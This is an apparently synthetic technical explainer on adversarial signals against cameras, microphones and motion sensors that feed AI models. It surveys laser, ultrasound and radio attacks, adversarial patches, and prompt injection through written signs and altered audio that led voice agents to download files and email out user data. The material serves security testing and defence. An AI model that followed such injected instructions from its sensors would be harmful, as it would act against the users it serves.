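# Adversarial signals against cameras, microphones and motion detectors that feed AI models

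## From physical signal to model output: how sensors can be misled

A sensor turns a physical quantity, such as light, sound or movement, into an electrical signal and then into numbers. Phones, cars, buildings and robots have cameras, microphones and motion detectors. The numbers from these sensors increasingly go to an AI model, which may describe a scene, answer a spoken question or move a robot arm. An adversarial signal is a physical signal that someone produces to make the model get the scene or the request wrong. Researchers have used printed patterns, written signs, lasers, radio interference, ultrasound and overlapping speech for this.

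Some of these signals exploit a flaw in the sensor hardware, while others pass through a sensor that works as designed and exploit a weakness in the model that processes its output. This difference largely determines which tests will find a weakness and which repairs can remove it.

### The sensor chain

*Phantom Menace* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks on a robot arm that takes spoken instructions through a microphone and monitors a table through cameras. This kind of robot contains most of the parts that an attacker can target.

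A microphone's diaphragm and a camera's image chip are transducers, which convert a physical stimulus such as sound or light into an electrical signal. Ideally the voltage is proportional to the stimulus, $v(t) = \alpha \cdot s(t)$, where $s(t)$ is the physical signal and $\alpha$ is the sensor's sensitivity. Real sensors are nonlinear over certain ranges, as Yu, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) point out in *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World*, and attackers can exploit this. The voltage is also weak and noisy, so an amplifier boosts it and a filter removes unwanted frequencies. An analogue-to-digital converter then measures the voltage at regular intervals and records each measurement in a fixed number of bits.

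Once the signal is data, a camera's image signal processor corrects and enhances the picture, and audio software may similarly clean up a recording. Some cameras also use readings from a small motion sensor to stabilise the image. A neural network, the encoder, then converts the picture or sound into lists of numbers called embeddings. A generative model processes these together with any text it has received and produces words, speech or movement commands piece by piece.

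Cryptography can protect the second half of this chain. If the camera signs each frame, nobody between the camera and the computer can alter a frame unnoticed. Trusted timestamps and source authentication also guard against replay. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of models for robots, notes that without them a delayed or replayed sensor stream may look valid. But a signature covers only the numbers produced by the conversion. If a laser has already added a false voltage at the transducer, the converter digitises it along with the true signal, and the signature on the result is still valid.

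Giechaskiel and Rasmussen (2020), in *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses*, treat it as a fundamental limit that no method authenticates the measurement itself or the analogue part of the connection. Putting the transducer and the converter on one chip with a digital output does not remove the problem, since sound has disturbed gyroscopes and accelerometers built that way.

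### In-band and out-of-band signals

An *in-band* signal is of the kind and range that a sensor is designed to measure, such as visible light for a camera. An *out-of-band* signal lies outside that range but still changes the sensor's output. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen chose the term "out-of-band" to unify a literature that had used "injection", "interference" and "spoofing" for much the same thing. In *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) then divided out-of-band signals into *out-of-range* signals, which are of the right physical kind but have the wrong frequency or strength, and *cross-field* signals, which are of the wrong physical kind.

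The table gives an example of each. Here, "motion detector" means either the infrared unit on a wall, which reacts when a warm body crosses its view, or the inertial sensor inside a phone or drone, which measures that device's own movement.

| Sensor | In-band | Out-of-range | Cross-field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | A sign or printed pattern in view | Infrared light at a camera meant for visible light | Radio interference on the link that carries the image |
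| Microphone | Audible speech | Ultrasound | Laser light that carries a voice signal |
| Motion detector | A real movement | Infrared light strong enough to saturate an infrared sensor | Sound that makes part of a gyroscope vibrate |

Three mechanisms explain most out-of-range effects. *Saturation* means that a component's output stops rising once its input passes a certain strength, so a bright enough beam makes the camera output only its maximum value. *Nonlinearity* means that a component's output is not proportional to its input, which creates new frequencies and can turn suitably shaped ultrasound into an apparent voice command inside the microphone. *Aliasing* occurs when a converter samples too slowly and records a fast signal as a slower one that was not in the input. Cross-field signals must first enter the circuit by an unintended route, such as a wire that acts as an antenna or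 a tiny moving part that resonates with a sound.

Experts disagree on how to classify attacks that use very strong light. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen exclude visible light aimed at a camera from their subject, because the attacker is manipulating the property that the camera measures. Yu and colleagues also count an intense infrared beam aimed at an infrared sensor as in-band. For Xiao and colleagues, strength matters as much as frequency, so both cases become out-of-range once the component saturates. Their definition is more useful to a tester, since saturation is a hardware limit whatever the colour of the light. A laboratory certificate for "out-of-band resistance" may therefore cover laser blinding or exclude it, depending on the definition the laboratory uses.

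A sensor's datasheet won't settle whether it has these weaknesses, because manufacturers mostly test accuracy with in-band signals. Xiao and colleagues found that even the standard tests for electromagnetic compatibility cover too few frequencies to reveal them. But they think an odd response deserves a repair only if it is efficient enough for someone to exploit.

### Adversarial examples and prompt injection

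An attacker who uses in-band signals leaves the hardware alone and works on the model. One way is an *adversarial example*, an input that someone alters on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026), a study of medical imaging, defines it through the smallest change that produces an incorrect prediction. With $x$ for the clean input, $\eta$ for the change, $f$ for the model and $y$ for the correct answer, the attacker solves

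$$\min_{\eta} \lVert \eta \rVert_p \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x+\eta) \neq y.$$

The norm $\lVert \eta \rVert_p$ measures the size of the change. With $p = 2$ it is the ordinary Euclidean length, and with $p = \infty$ it is the largest change to any single pixel. Finding the true minimum is hard for a large network, so researchers usually fix a budget $\epsilon$ and look for the most damaging change within it:

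$$\max_{\eta} \mathcal{L}\big(f(x+\eta)\big) \quad \text{such that} \quad \lVert \eta \rVert_p \leq \epsilon.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the output has moved towards what the attacker wants. *Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?* (2026) applies this form to models that review scientific papers. The attacker alters a figure almost invisibly, and $\mathcal{L}$ increases as the score becomes more inflated. In this white-box attack, the attacker has access to the model's internals and uses them to calculate which way to nudge each pixel, then applies a small step and repeats.

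The pixel budget suits a digital file better than a street. An adversarial patch (a printed pattern, computed against a model, that changes the output when it is in view) can be as garish as its maker likes, but it has to work from different distances and angles. And someone with a laser or a loudspeaker cannot set pixel values at all. Xiao and colleagues describe attacks that optimise the physical signal instead. In the same notation, the attacker searches over the signals $s$ that the equipment can produce:

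$$\max_{s} \mathcal{L}\big(f(T(x,s))\big),$$

where $x$ is now the scene and $T$ is the response of the sensor to the scene and the signal together. A model of $T$ that is wrong gives an attack that works on the computer and fails in the room.

*Prompt injection* is an instruction hidden in the data a model receives, which the model follows as if its user had given it. It requires no distortion of the signal. The simplest example is a written sign in front of a camera. The camera records the sign accurately and the model reads every word correctly, but then treats the words as a command. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, separate this from attacks that corrupt the raw observation, because those call for more robust perception, whereas prompt injection calls for a rule about who may give orders. They argue that filtering for malicious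 text is not enough, since even an innocent sentence may have no authority to override the user's goal.

Liu and colleagues' categories do not match the division between in-band and out-of-band signals. They group adversarial patches with lasers and other attacks on perception, even though a patch is in-band because the camera records it accurately. For any attack, it helps to ask both whether the sensor measured what was there and whether the model interpreted that measurement correctly.

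An adversarial example can also deliver a prompt injection. In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered recordings so that a model's own response would contain an instruction they had chosen, which the model then acted on. The attacker in their experiments controlled only the audio data and neither saw nor changed the user's request. This differs from a jailbreak, in which the user is the attacker.

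### From a wrong label to a wrong action

A conventional image classifier picks one label from a fixed list. An attack succeeds if it makes the classifier pick a wrong label, and any harm depends on what other software does with that label. A generative model composes open-ended output, so an attacker can try to steer the whole response, most simply to produce a wrong answer. A *vision-language model* takes images and text and answers in text. *Devil in the Lens* (2026) examines such models in smart glasses and other assistive devices, where misleading text in the wearer's surroundings can influence what the wearer learns about those surroundings.

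If the model can call tools, an attack can make it take wrong actions as well as give wrong answers. Chen and colleagues got commercial voice agents from Mistral AI and Microsoft Azure to run sensitive searches, download malicious files and email out user information. If the model controls a robot, errors compound, because a false image changes the robot's first movement and the camera then takes the next image from the wrong position. Liu and colleagues therefore regard the size of the pixel change as a poor guide to the danger. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From bits to atoms*, add that filters for harmful text give little protection here, because a harmless-sounding instruction can still lead to a movement that is dangerous in the robot's surroundings.

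Interfering with a sensor does not always mislead the model. Models tolerate a fair amount of noise, and Xiao and colleagues report that voice commands replayed through ultrasound do not easily pass intelligent speaker verification. According to Yu and colleagues, an attack requires that the system accept the signal as plausible input and that its behaviour change in a way that matters. Many demonstrations show only that the system accepts the signal.

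How far an error spreads through a system also depends on how the sensor is connected to the model. Speech systems have two basic designs. A pipeline transcribes the speech and passes the text to a language model. An *audio-language model* takes in the sound without a transcript and answers in text or speech. To process the sound, it converts it into discrete audio tokens, projects continuous acoustic features into the text embedding space, or does both.

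*AuRA* (2026) describes the transcript as a bottleneck between speech and language. Only words get through, so the model can't pick up tone of voice, but this helps security because someone can inspect the words before the system acts. OpenAI's developer guide, *Voice agents*, gives this as a reason to choose the transcribing pipeline, with policy checks on the text before the agent responds. The guide also offers a single model for audio, reasoning and tools, and a hybrid in which a live model handles the conversation while a separate backend does the reasoning and calls the tools. Transcripts still have limits, because a recogniser can correctly transcribe a command from a stranger.

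The contrast is weaker in practice than in theory. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) compared speech models with pipelines built on the same underlying language model, which removes differences in reasoning ability. One speech model, Ultravox, agreed with its matching pipeline almost perfectly when sorting news stories by topic (0.93 on a scale where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance). When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time. Qwen2-Audio behaved much less like its pipeline, with agreement of 0.54 when judging sentiment.

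When background chatter was as loud as the speaker, a pipeline with a strong recogniser lost 0.5 to 4.2 points of accuracy across three tasks that depend only on the words, while the direct models lost 3.9 to 12.7 points on two of them. Billa's tests included Gemini 2.0 Flash and other models that are now old, and chatter is not an attack. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a newer architecture must handle noise better or process speech in a wholly different way.

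A *vision-language-action model* turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. *Characterizing VLA Models* (2026) divides it into a vision encoder, a reasoning engine and an action stage. In *OpenVLA* (2024), an open model that many experiments use, the vision encoder combines two pretrained networks and turns each image into a set of embeddings. A small projector maps these into the input space of a language model with 7 billion parameters. The model learned from 970,000 robot demonstrations to produce movements instead of text.

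The action stage comes in two main forms. Some models divide each range of movement into bins and predict a bin the way a language model predicts the next word. Others use a specialised decoder to generate a smooth path for the joints or the gripper.

An attacker may need to disrupt only the first stage of the model. One patch attack described in *Physical AI* disturbs visual features that different models share, so it does not depend on a particular action stage. Spoken instructions usually take a different route because, as Lu and colleagues explain, these robots generally transcribe speech first. A single robot can therefore send camera images directly to the model but transcribe audio from its microphone first, so each path needs its own tests.

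### What the attacker wants

Attackers may want to disrupt a system, feed it false readings or avoid detection. Disruption makes the sensor or the model unusable, for example by blinding a camera or freezing a robot. A false reading looks legitimate but is wrong, like a command that nobody in the room spoke. When an attacker avoids detection, a person or object is missing from the output while everything else looks normal. *See No Evil* (2025) describes an attack of this last kind on software that follows objects described in words. The attack succeeds when the tracker loses its target or confuses it with another.

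Disruption is generally the easiest aim. Yu and colleagues explain that a constant signal, if strong enough, can often spoil a reading, whereas producing a chosen false reading requires a signal whose shape survives the whole sensor chain. Robots show the same pattern. *Physical AI* reviews an evaluation, conducted in simulation and on real machines, in which most attacks caused aimless failures or frozen movements. Such failures are serious on a production line, but they fall far short of giving the attacker control. An attack success rate is the share of trials in which the attacker's stated aim is met, so it means little unless the reader knows that aim.

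### Two fields that met late

Sensor security and adversarial machine learning developed separately. Sensor security came out of hardware research, where Foo Kune and colleagues showed that low-power signals could trick cardiac implants into withholding pacing or delivering shocks. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen brought such scattered work together in 2020. Adversarial machine learning studied the model and mostly assumed the sensor was reliable. The division persists in a survey by Xiao and colleagues, which leaves out physical adversarial examples because they do not exploit a flaw in the sensor. Multimodal models brought the two fields together. Lu and colleagues, three of whom also worked on that survey, complained that sensor researchers had tested individual sensing modules while attacks on vision-language-action models had mostly altered digital inputs, and they ran eight known sensor attacks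 against four such models. *See No Evil* pairs small pixel changes with acoustic and electromagnetic attacks on the same tracker. By August 2026, Liu and colleagues had counted 58 studies of attacks on robots and similar agents, 29 of which involved perception and sensors, but they found that real-world validation still lagged behind digital tests.

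## Choosing what to test: attackers, known cases and legal requirements

Even a home robot with three sensors is open to more attacks than most teams have time to test. Teams can first list every sensor and every way a signal can reach it, then list what the model's output can trigger, and then rank the attacks.

### Entry points and consequences

Suppose the robot has a camera, a microphone and an inertial sensor as its motion detector. It answers spoken requests, fetches things and can unlock the front door. The lens and the microphone opening are obvious entry points for an attack, but the image cable, the microphone wiring and the charging dock are easier to forget. According to Xiao and colleagues, interference sent along a power cable has worked at more than 10 metres, and a second sensor does not protect against it because the same signal can reach both.

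An attack on one sensor can also disrupt another. *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how sound can blur a camera's picture by shaking the inertial sensor in its stabiliser. But in *PhyFuzz* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), sound had no noticeable effect on two cameras without stabilisers. This attack is therefore worth testing only if the robot's camera has a stabiliser.

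Zhang and colleagues developed a method for cars and drones that can help with listing the consequences. They draw a graph that leads from a physical attack through software errors to a physical event such as a collision. Each arrow carries a condition that must hold for the error to spread further. Many conditions concern precision (how closely the attacker controls the error) or continuity (how reliably the error lasts from one camera frame to the next). For instance, if an attack succeeds in fewer than 90% of frames, they rate its continuity as medium at best. Medium continuity is enough to disrupt software that tracks objects, but not to directly disrupt software that predicts where those objects will go. However, tracking can smooth a patchy error into a continuous one, which then makes the prediction fail too.

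A graph for the home robot might start with a written note in front of the camera. Each arrow represents a condition for the attack to continue. First the note must be legible, then the model must treat text in view as an instruction, and finally the lock must open without a code. If the owner's settings prevent the lock from opening without a code, the tester can give this route lower priority.

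Fifteen specialists in vehicle security reviewed such graphs for attacks they knew well, and 73% estimated that an expert could draw one in under an hour, but only 53% were satisfied with how the graphs represent uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues left out vehicles driven by foundation models, so their detailed rules about tracking and prediction may not apply to a robot that runs on a single large model, though the practice of writing a condition on each arrow does.

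### Ranking the attacks

Xiao and colleagues score out-of-band attacks on the attacker's prior knowledge, the distance, and the cost and size of the equipment. They treat size as a sign of how easily an attacker could hide the equipment. They leave out harm because they are comparing the attacks' practicality. Xu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Sensor Spoofing Attacks against Robotic Vehicles*, had already judged attacks by aggressivity and stealthiness as well as practicality. A tester needs all of these criteria and also needs to record whether the attacker must see the target.

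The table applies them to the imagined robot. The distances and costs of the out-of-band attacks are the best results in Xiao and colleagues' comparison. The order and the last column depend on what this robot is allowed to do.

| Attack, highest priority first | Distance | Line of sight | Prior knowledge | Cost | Concealment | Worst likely harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary speech from a stranger or a television | Earshot | No | None | Almost nothing | Audible | Door unlocked |
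| Written note in view | Reading distance | Yes | None | Almost nothing | Visible, easy to overlook | Door unlocked |
| Ultrasound at the microphone | About 20 m | Clear path through air | None about the sensor | Often $100–1,000 | Inaudible unless too strong | Door unlocked |
| Laser at the microphone | Over 10 m | Yes | Little | $1,000–5,000 | Silent, but needs steady aim | Door unlocked |
| Interference through the power cable | Over 10 m of cable | No | Frequencies that the circuit picks up | $1,000–10,000 | Equipment can be out of sight | False audio, several sensors disturbed |
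| Strong light at the camera | Over 10 m | Yes | None about the sensor | Under $100 | Beam may be visible | Collision or halt |
| Printed patch | Viewing distance | Yes | A similar model | Price of a print | Can pass as decoration | Object or person missed |
| Sound at the inertial sensor | Under 8 m | No | Resonant frequency | From under $100 | Often audible | Wrong movement |
| Radio interference at the camera | Under 1 m | No | Frequencies that the circuit picks up | Over $5,000 | Bulky | Corrupted picture |

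The table ranks attacks by harm and, where the harm is similar, puts those that require less of the attacker first. Adding up scores would be a mistake, because an easy way to make the robot pause could then rank above a difficult way to open the door. Permissions matter more than any other entry. If the lock requires a code on the owner's phone, the attacks in the first four rows lose their worst consequence, and those that cause collisions move to the top.

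An attack's need for prior knowledge of the sensor deserves less weight than it seems to, because if a robot is on sale to the public, an attacker can buy one and study it at home. Xiao and colleagues call attacks that need such knowledge "white-box", a different use of the term from the one that means access to an AI model's internals. What an attacker learns from one unit may not transfer perfectly to another. Zheng and colleagues found that two common motion sensors reacted to somewhat different frequencies from those in earlier studies, and they suspect differences between production batches.

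### How practical are sensor attacks?

Researchers disagree about how many of these attacks work outside a laboratory. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that attackers in the literature "tend to adopt favorable threat models", and they try to settle the question with a quantitative comparison.

Cost and range differ sharply by type of signal. Most ultrasound attacks on microphones use inexpensive equipment, some of it hand-held. Hand-held laser equipment that costs under $100 can saturate an optical sensor from more than 10 metres away. Most radio interference attacks worked only within 10 centimetres, and many used equipment that cost over $10,000. Xiao and colleagues expect some of these costs to fall, because researchers often use laboratory instruments that are far more capable than the attack requires.

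The best distance and the smallest device in a row usually come from different experiments. Ultrasound needs larger equipment to reach farther, and more power can make the signal audible. Even a handheld laser has to stay on a tiny target, so long-range set-ups often use a tripod. The table therefore shows the outer limits of each method, not the performance of a single device.

Zhang and colleagues are more sceptical. Reviewing 121 papers on vehicles, they conclude that sound and radio attacks on motion sensors require close range and precise alignment, and that background noise, mounting and shielding all make the attacks less reliable. They also ask whether an error persists through the rest of the system, since a car's camera may still detect an object that an attacker has removed from its laser scanner's data. Yet researchers had tested only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or position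 estimates against a system that combines sensors.

These two surveys conflict less than they appear to, because Xiao and colleagues mostly measured whether a signal could reach and change a sensor, while Zhang and colleagues looked for a change in the vehicle's behaviour. The second survey offers little reassurance about the home robot, which has one sensor of each kind and nothing to check a false voice command against.

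Kim, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Study of Physical Sensor Attack Hardness*, tried to replicate known attacks on drones and similar vehicles. They tested six types of attack, including sound aimed at motion sensors and images projected on the floor below a camera. They tried each type at the strength demonstrated in earlier papers and in a worst case where the attacker corrupts every sensor of the targeted kind. Six of the twelve attacks failed at first. In an outdoor trial, false satellite-positioning signals didn't change the vehicle's estimate of its position.

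Kim and colleagues then built a tool that runs attacks in simulation and searches for the conditions they depend on. An attack needed 4.4 conditions on average, many of which the original papers had not mentioned. When the conditions were met and the attacks were tuned, 11 of the 12 worked. They also checked 30,059 logs from real users and found that, on average, 57.08% of real configurations met an attack's conditions.

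Xiao and colleagues cite this study as a sign that sensor attacks may pose little threat to some applications, but Kim and colleagues drew nearly the opposite conclusion. Developers of three popular drone control programs had told Kim's team that newer hardware and well-tuned filters would stop the attacks, or that the problem belonged to hardware designers, and the team called these beliefs misconceptions. The simulation starts from sensor readings that the attacker has already corrupted, so the 57% figure measures how many vehicles would respond badly to false readings, not how often an attacker could produce them in practice.

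Tests on finished products have also had mixed results. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, put stickers on stop signs and 25 mph signs to hide them from four commercial car models. The cars' software was closed, so they computed the patterns on publicly available AI models. Of 30 combinations of sign, method, public AI model and car, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, against an average of 51.6% in the original papers. But some attacks worked every time on a particular function of a particular car, including one whose original paper had reported a success rate below 20%.

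Wang and colleagues traced much of the gap to memory. Once a commercial system detects a sign, it typically remembers the sign and its position until the car has passed. To hide a sign, an attacker must therefore defeat every detection along the way, whereas a fake sign has to succeed only once. If each of $n$ detections fell to the attack independently with probability $p$, the two chances would be

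$$P_{\text{hide}} = p^n \qquad \text{and} \qquad P_{\text{appear}} = 1-(1-p)^n.$$

With $p = 0.9$ and $n = 10$, the sign stays hidden in about 35% of approaches, while a fake sign appears in nearly all of them. Real frames are not independent, and Wang and colleagues used more detailed measures. Under these measures, the success rates of some attacks fell from about 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full access to the model. A low average success rate does not justify skipping a product, and the result for one car is weak evidence about another.

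### Cases outside the laboratory

The clearest accidents involve ordinary speech. In January 2017 a television presenter in San Diego repeated a story about a child who had ordered a dollhouse through Amazon's Alexa assistant, and viewers complained that their own devices had tried to order one. In 2018 an Amazon Echo in Portland, Oregon, recorded a family's private conversation and sent it to one of their contacts. Amazon confirmed the incident and said the device had misheard remarks as a wake word, a request to send a message and a confirmation.

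A deliberate case followed the dollhouse episode within months. In April 2017 Burger King broadcast an advertisement that woke Google Home speakers and made them read out a description of a hamburger. Google blocked the recording the same day, but Burger King then aired altered versions that worked, which showed that blocking one known recording gives little protection. The advertisement was a publicity stunt, but it met the definition of an attack because a stranger gave the speakers a command their owners had not approved.

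Most known attacks on road sign recognition are demonstrations by researchers. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) describes altered signs that consistently misled a commercial car's recognition system in real driving, and presents this as the first such success against a commercial system. In 2020 the security company McAfee reported that a short strip of tape on a 35 mph sign made the camera in two 2016 Tesla models read it as 85 mph, after which the car began to accelerate. Other researchers misled driver assistance systems with projected images and with a road sign shown briefly on a digital billboard. These tests show that a product can fail on the road, but they involved no victims and often covered only one or two vehicle models.

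Official warnings about sensor hardware are rarer. In March 2017 the US government's emergency response team for industrial control systems issued an alert about design flaws in accelerometers from several manufacturers, after researchers used sound to falsify the sensors' readings. Such an alert confirms that the flaw is real but isn't evidence that anyone has exploited it.

Giechaskiel and Rasmussen wrote in their 2020 survey that researchers had openly conducted out-of-band attacks only in laboratories. The cases with smart speakers and road signs are consistent with this, because the microphones recorded audible speech and the cameras recorded visible signs, so neither was out-of-band. The disasters that Xiao and colleagues mention in their survey, including aircraft crashes and deaths caused by industrial robots, are also consistent with it, since they involved faulty measurements and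 no attacker. But the lack of known cases is weak evidence that malicious use has not happened. If a laser blinded a robot's camera for a few seconds, the log would look like a glitch, and few owners would suspect an attack. For now, the known cases support testing speech and signs first, but they give no reliable rate for other attacks.

### Searching for unknown flaws

A list of known attacks also misses flaws that nobody has looked for. Engineers usually search for these with a sweep test, in which they play one frequency after another at a sensor and watch its output. Zheng and colleagues instead used fuzzing, a method from software testing in which a program generates unusual inputs and uses the responses to choose the next ones.

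Their system describes each test signal by its frequency, strength, starting phase and modulation (the way a slower pattern rides on the main signal). It begins at random and sends the signal as sound, laser light or radio waves. It then compares ten statistical features of the sensor's output, such as the average and the spread, with those of a long undisturbed recording. Each feature becomes a whole number that expresses how far it lies outside the normal range, and together these numbers form a vector $V$. The next round starts from the signal with the highest fitness,

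$$F = 0.2\,\lvert V \rvert + 0.8\, d_{\min},$$

where $\lvert V \rvert$ is the size of the disturbance and $d_{\min}$ is the distance from $V$ to the nearest response already on record. The heavier weight on $d_{\min}$ keeps the search moving towards new kinds of failure, where it would otherwise collect hundreds of examples of one kind.

The researchers tested 13 sensors of 9 types, including microphones, cameras, motion sensors and pressure sensors, and identified 46 vulnerabilities, 6 of them previously undisclosed. Their search found both known kinds of acoustic flaw in one accelerometer within 100 tests, while a sweep needed 2,098. On average, the search found the full variety of flaws 27 times faster than a sweep, though one microphone accounts for much of that average and the gain for a gyroscope was less than threefold. Sound tests took six to seven hours per sensor and radio tests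 took twelve to fourteen, which is practical for a product team.

The number 46 is a poor measure of danger, because the system records any disturbance above about twice the sensor's normal noise. Sound shifted an accelerometer's reading by up to 27% of its range, and ultrasound shifted one microphone's by up to 47%, but radio waves shifted a light sensor's output by only 0.5%. Zheng and colleagues confirmed by hand that all the flaws could falsify a reading, but this doesn't show whether a model would act on a change of 0.5%.

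The team also tested bare sensors from 10 centimetres away, without an extra amplifier. They argue that a flaw that needs a stronger signal at that distance would be unrealistic to exploit. A robot's case may block some of the attacks they found, while an attacker with an amplifier may achieve more, so a sensor that passes the test may still be vulnerable. The method has not yet covered sensors that send out their own signal, such as laser scanners, or interference through the power supply. After the team disclosed the six new flaws, most vendors agreed to notify the manufacturers. Two manufacturers, responsible for three of the flaws, asked for full reports and passed them to their security teams.

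### What the rules require

In the European Union, the main provision is Article 15 of the AI Act, the 2024 law that regulates AI systems by risk. It requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. It also explicitly names adversarial examples, which developers must take measures against where appropriate. This wording clearly covers a printed patch, but a laser aimed at a microphone fits better under the general duty to resist outsiders who exploit a system's vulnerabilities.

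This duty does not apply yet. The European Parliament adopted amendments in June 2026, and Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports the new dates. High-risk systems in the eight areas listed in Annex III, which include biometrics, employment and law enforcement, have until 2 December 2027, 16 months later than before. The remaining high-risk systems, mostly AI in products already covered by EU safety law, have until August 2028. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and thinks the EU has only gained time.

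A home robot is not automatically high-risk, but it could become so if, for example, it inferred people's emotions, or if its AI were a safety component of a product that needs outside approval. Even if it were not high-risk, it would have to meet the security requirements that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets for connected products.

Cars have had binding rules for longer. UN Regulation No. 155, which the EU applies to all new cars, requires manufacturers to run a cybersecurity management system, assess the risks to each vehicle type and test their protections before approval. Its list of threats includes interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors. Manufacturers must therefore consider such attacks, but they and the approval authority choose the signals, distances and success rates.

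The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, most recently revised in March 2025. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the model's life at which they occur. In its terms, a printed patch is an evasion attack, and a written note that gives a robot orders is an indirect prompt injection. This shared vocabulary helps a buyer and a supplier agree on what a test covered. But the taxonomy covers attacks on models, so a contract that refers only to its categories could leave out the microphone's response to ultrasound or the camera's response to radio interference. The buyer has to name those tests separately, along with the distance and the attack success rate that would count as a failure.

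## Testing cameras with printed patterns and altered objects

Most researchers who design adversarial patches test them by pasting them into digital images. For example, *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (2026) acknowledges that its evaluation was mainly digital and did not fully account for sensor noise, lighting or camera angle. Digital success rates are weak evidence of how well a poster on a wall would fool a camera, so a tester has to print the pattern and photograph it.

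### Why a pattern fails after printing

A printer cannot reproduce every colour in the file, and the light in the room changes the colours further. Viewing the pattern at an angle squeezes it, movement blurs it, and image compression discards fine detail. Distance is especially damaging because a camera has a fixed number of pixels. A sign twice as far away covers a quarter as many, so small details merge into their surroundings.

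Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, printed altered stop signs on A4 paper and photographed them from two distances. At half a metre, one attack cut the detection rate from 65% for clean signs to 29%. At 1.5 metres it made almost no difference, with the detector finding 28% of the clean signs and 27% of the altered ones. A coarser pattern, computed against a different model, worked better at the longer distance, cutting detection from 67% to 47% at half a metre and from 30% to 7% at 1.5 metres. Each pattern worked best at a particular distance, so the team argued that a passing car would read most frames correctly.

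### Expectation over transformation

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, answered this objection by including the expected changes in the calculation. Their method, *expectation over transformation*, looks for one altered object that works on average over many views:

$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\log P(y^{*} \mid t(x'))\big] \;-\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[d\big(t(x'),\,t(x)\big)\big].$$

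Here $x$ is the original image or surface and $x'$ is the altered one. A transformation $t$ turns either into what the camera might record, for example by shrinking, rotating or darkening it. $\mathcal{D}$ is the range of transformations that the attacker expects, with their probabilities, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over that range. $P(y^{*} \mid t(x'))$ is the probability that the model gives the attacker's chosen answer $y^{*}$ for that view. The second term penalizes visible changes. In it, $d$ measures how different the two versions look to the camera, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. A computer can't average over every possible view, so at each step it draws a random sample of them and adjusts $x'$ to improve the result on that sample.

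In this invented example, an attacker has two patches and knows how likely each one is to work at each of three distances. The last column gives the first term of the objective, with equal weight on each distance.

| | 2 m | 5 m | 10 m | Average probability | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch A, optimised at 2 m | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.40 | −1.55 |
| Patch B, optimised over all three | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.65 | −0.43 |

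Patch A scores higher at 2 metres but lower overall. It almost always fails at 10 metres, and the logarithm makes the penalty for near-certain failure especially large. This pushes the search towards patches that work tolerably at every distance.

The method guarantees nothing outside $\mathcal{D}$. A wider range generally requires a more visible change, and no solution exists if the range is too wide. A tester who receives a patch needs to know which views its maker included. If the patch fails at 20 metres but its maker only included distances up to 10, the failure shows a limit of the patch, not necessarily a strength of the camera system.

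Early physical tests mostly targeted image classifiers. In 2016 Kurakin and colleagues photographed printed adversarial images with a phone, and according to *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a large portion of them still fooled the classifier. Sharif and colleagues made patterned spectacle frames that misled face recognition from a single frontal viewpoint. Athalye and colleagues then 3D-printed a turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs from many angles, and a turtle in only 2. The classifier labelled their baseball an espresso in 59 of 100 photographs. It labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time. Brown and colleagues used the same method to make the first adversarial patch, and *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (2017) tested stickers on road signs.

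### PhysPatch: a stop sign that is not there

Guo, Jia and colleagues (*PhysPatch*, AAAI 2026) tried to make vision-language models report a stop sign where there was none. They used 992 street scenes from the driving dataset nuScenes and asked each model which object was most likely to influence the car's next decision.

To place the patch, software divides the scene into regions, and GPT-4o picks one where someone could plausibly put an advertisement, such as a wall or the side of a parked vehicle. The method then adjusts the patch's shape and content together until it covers about 1% of the picture. The researchers had no access to the target models' internals, so they computed the patch on three public image encoders, moving its embeddings towards those of a picture with a stop sign.

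Across 12 models, the attack success rate ranged from 10.9% for Qwen2.5-VL-max to 40.3% for GPT-4o, with Claude Sonnet 4 at 14.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 25.4%. The strongest of eight rival methods ranged from 9.5% to 34.3%, while two older patch attacks, designed for simpler vision models, never exceeded 8.8%. Without a patch, no model reported the sign. GPT-4o, one of the models under attack, also judged whether each answer counted as a success, so a careful tester would have people check a sample of its verdicts. All 12 models are at least a year old, and their ranking is no guide to current ones.

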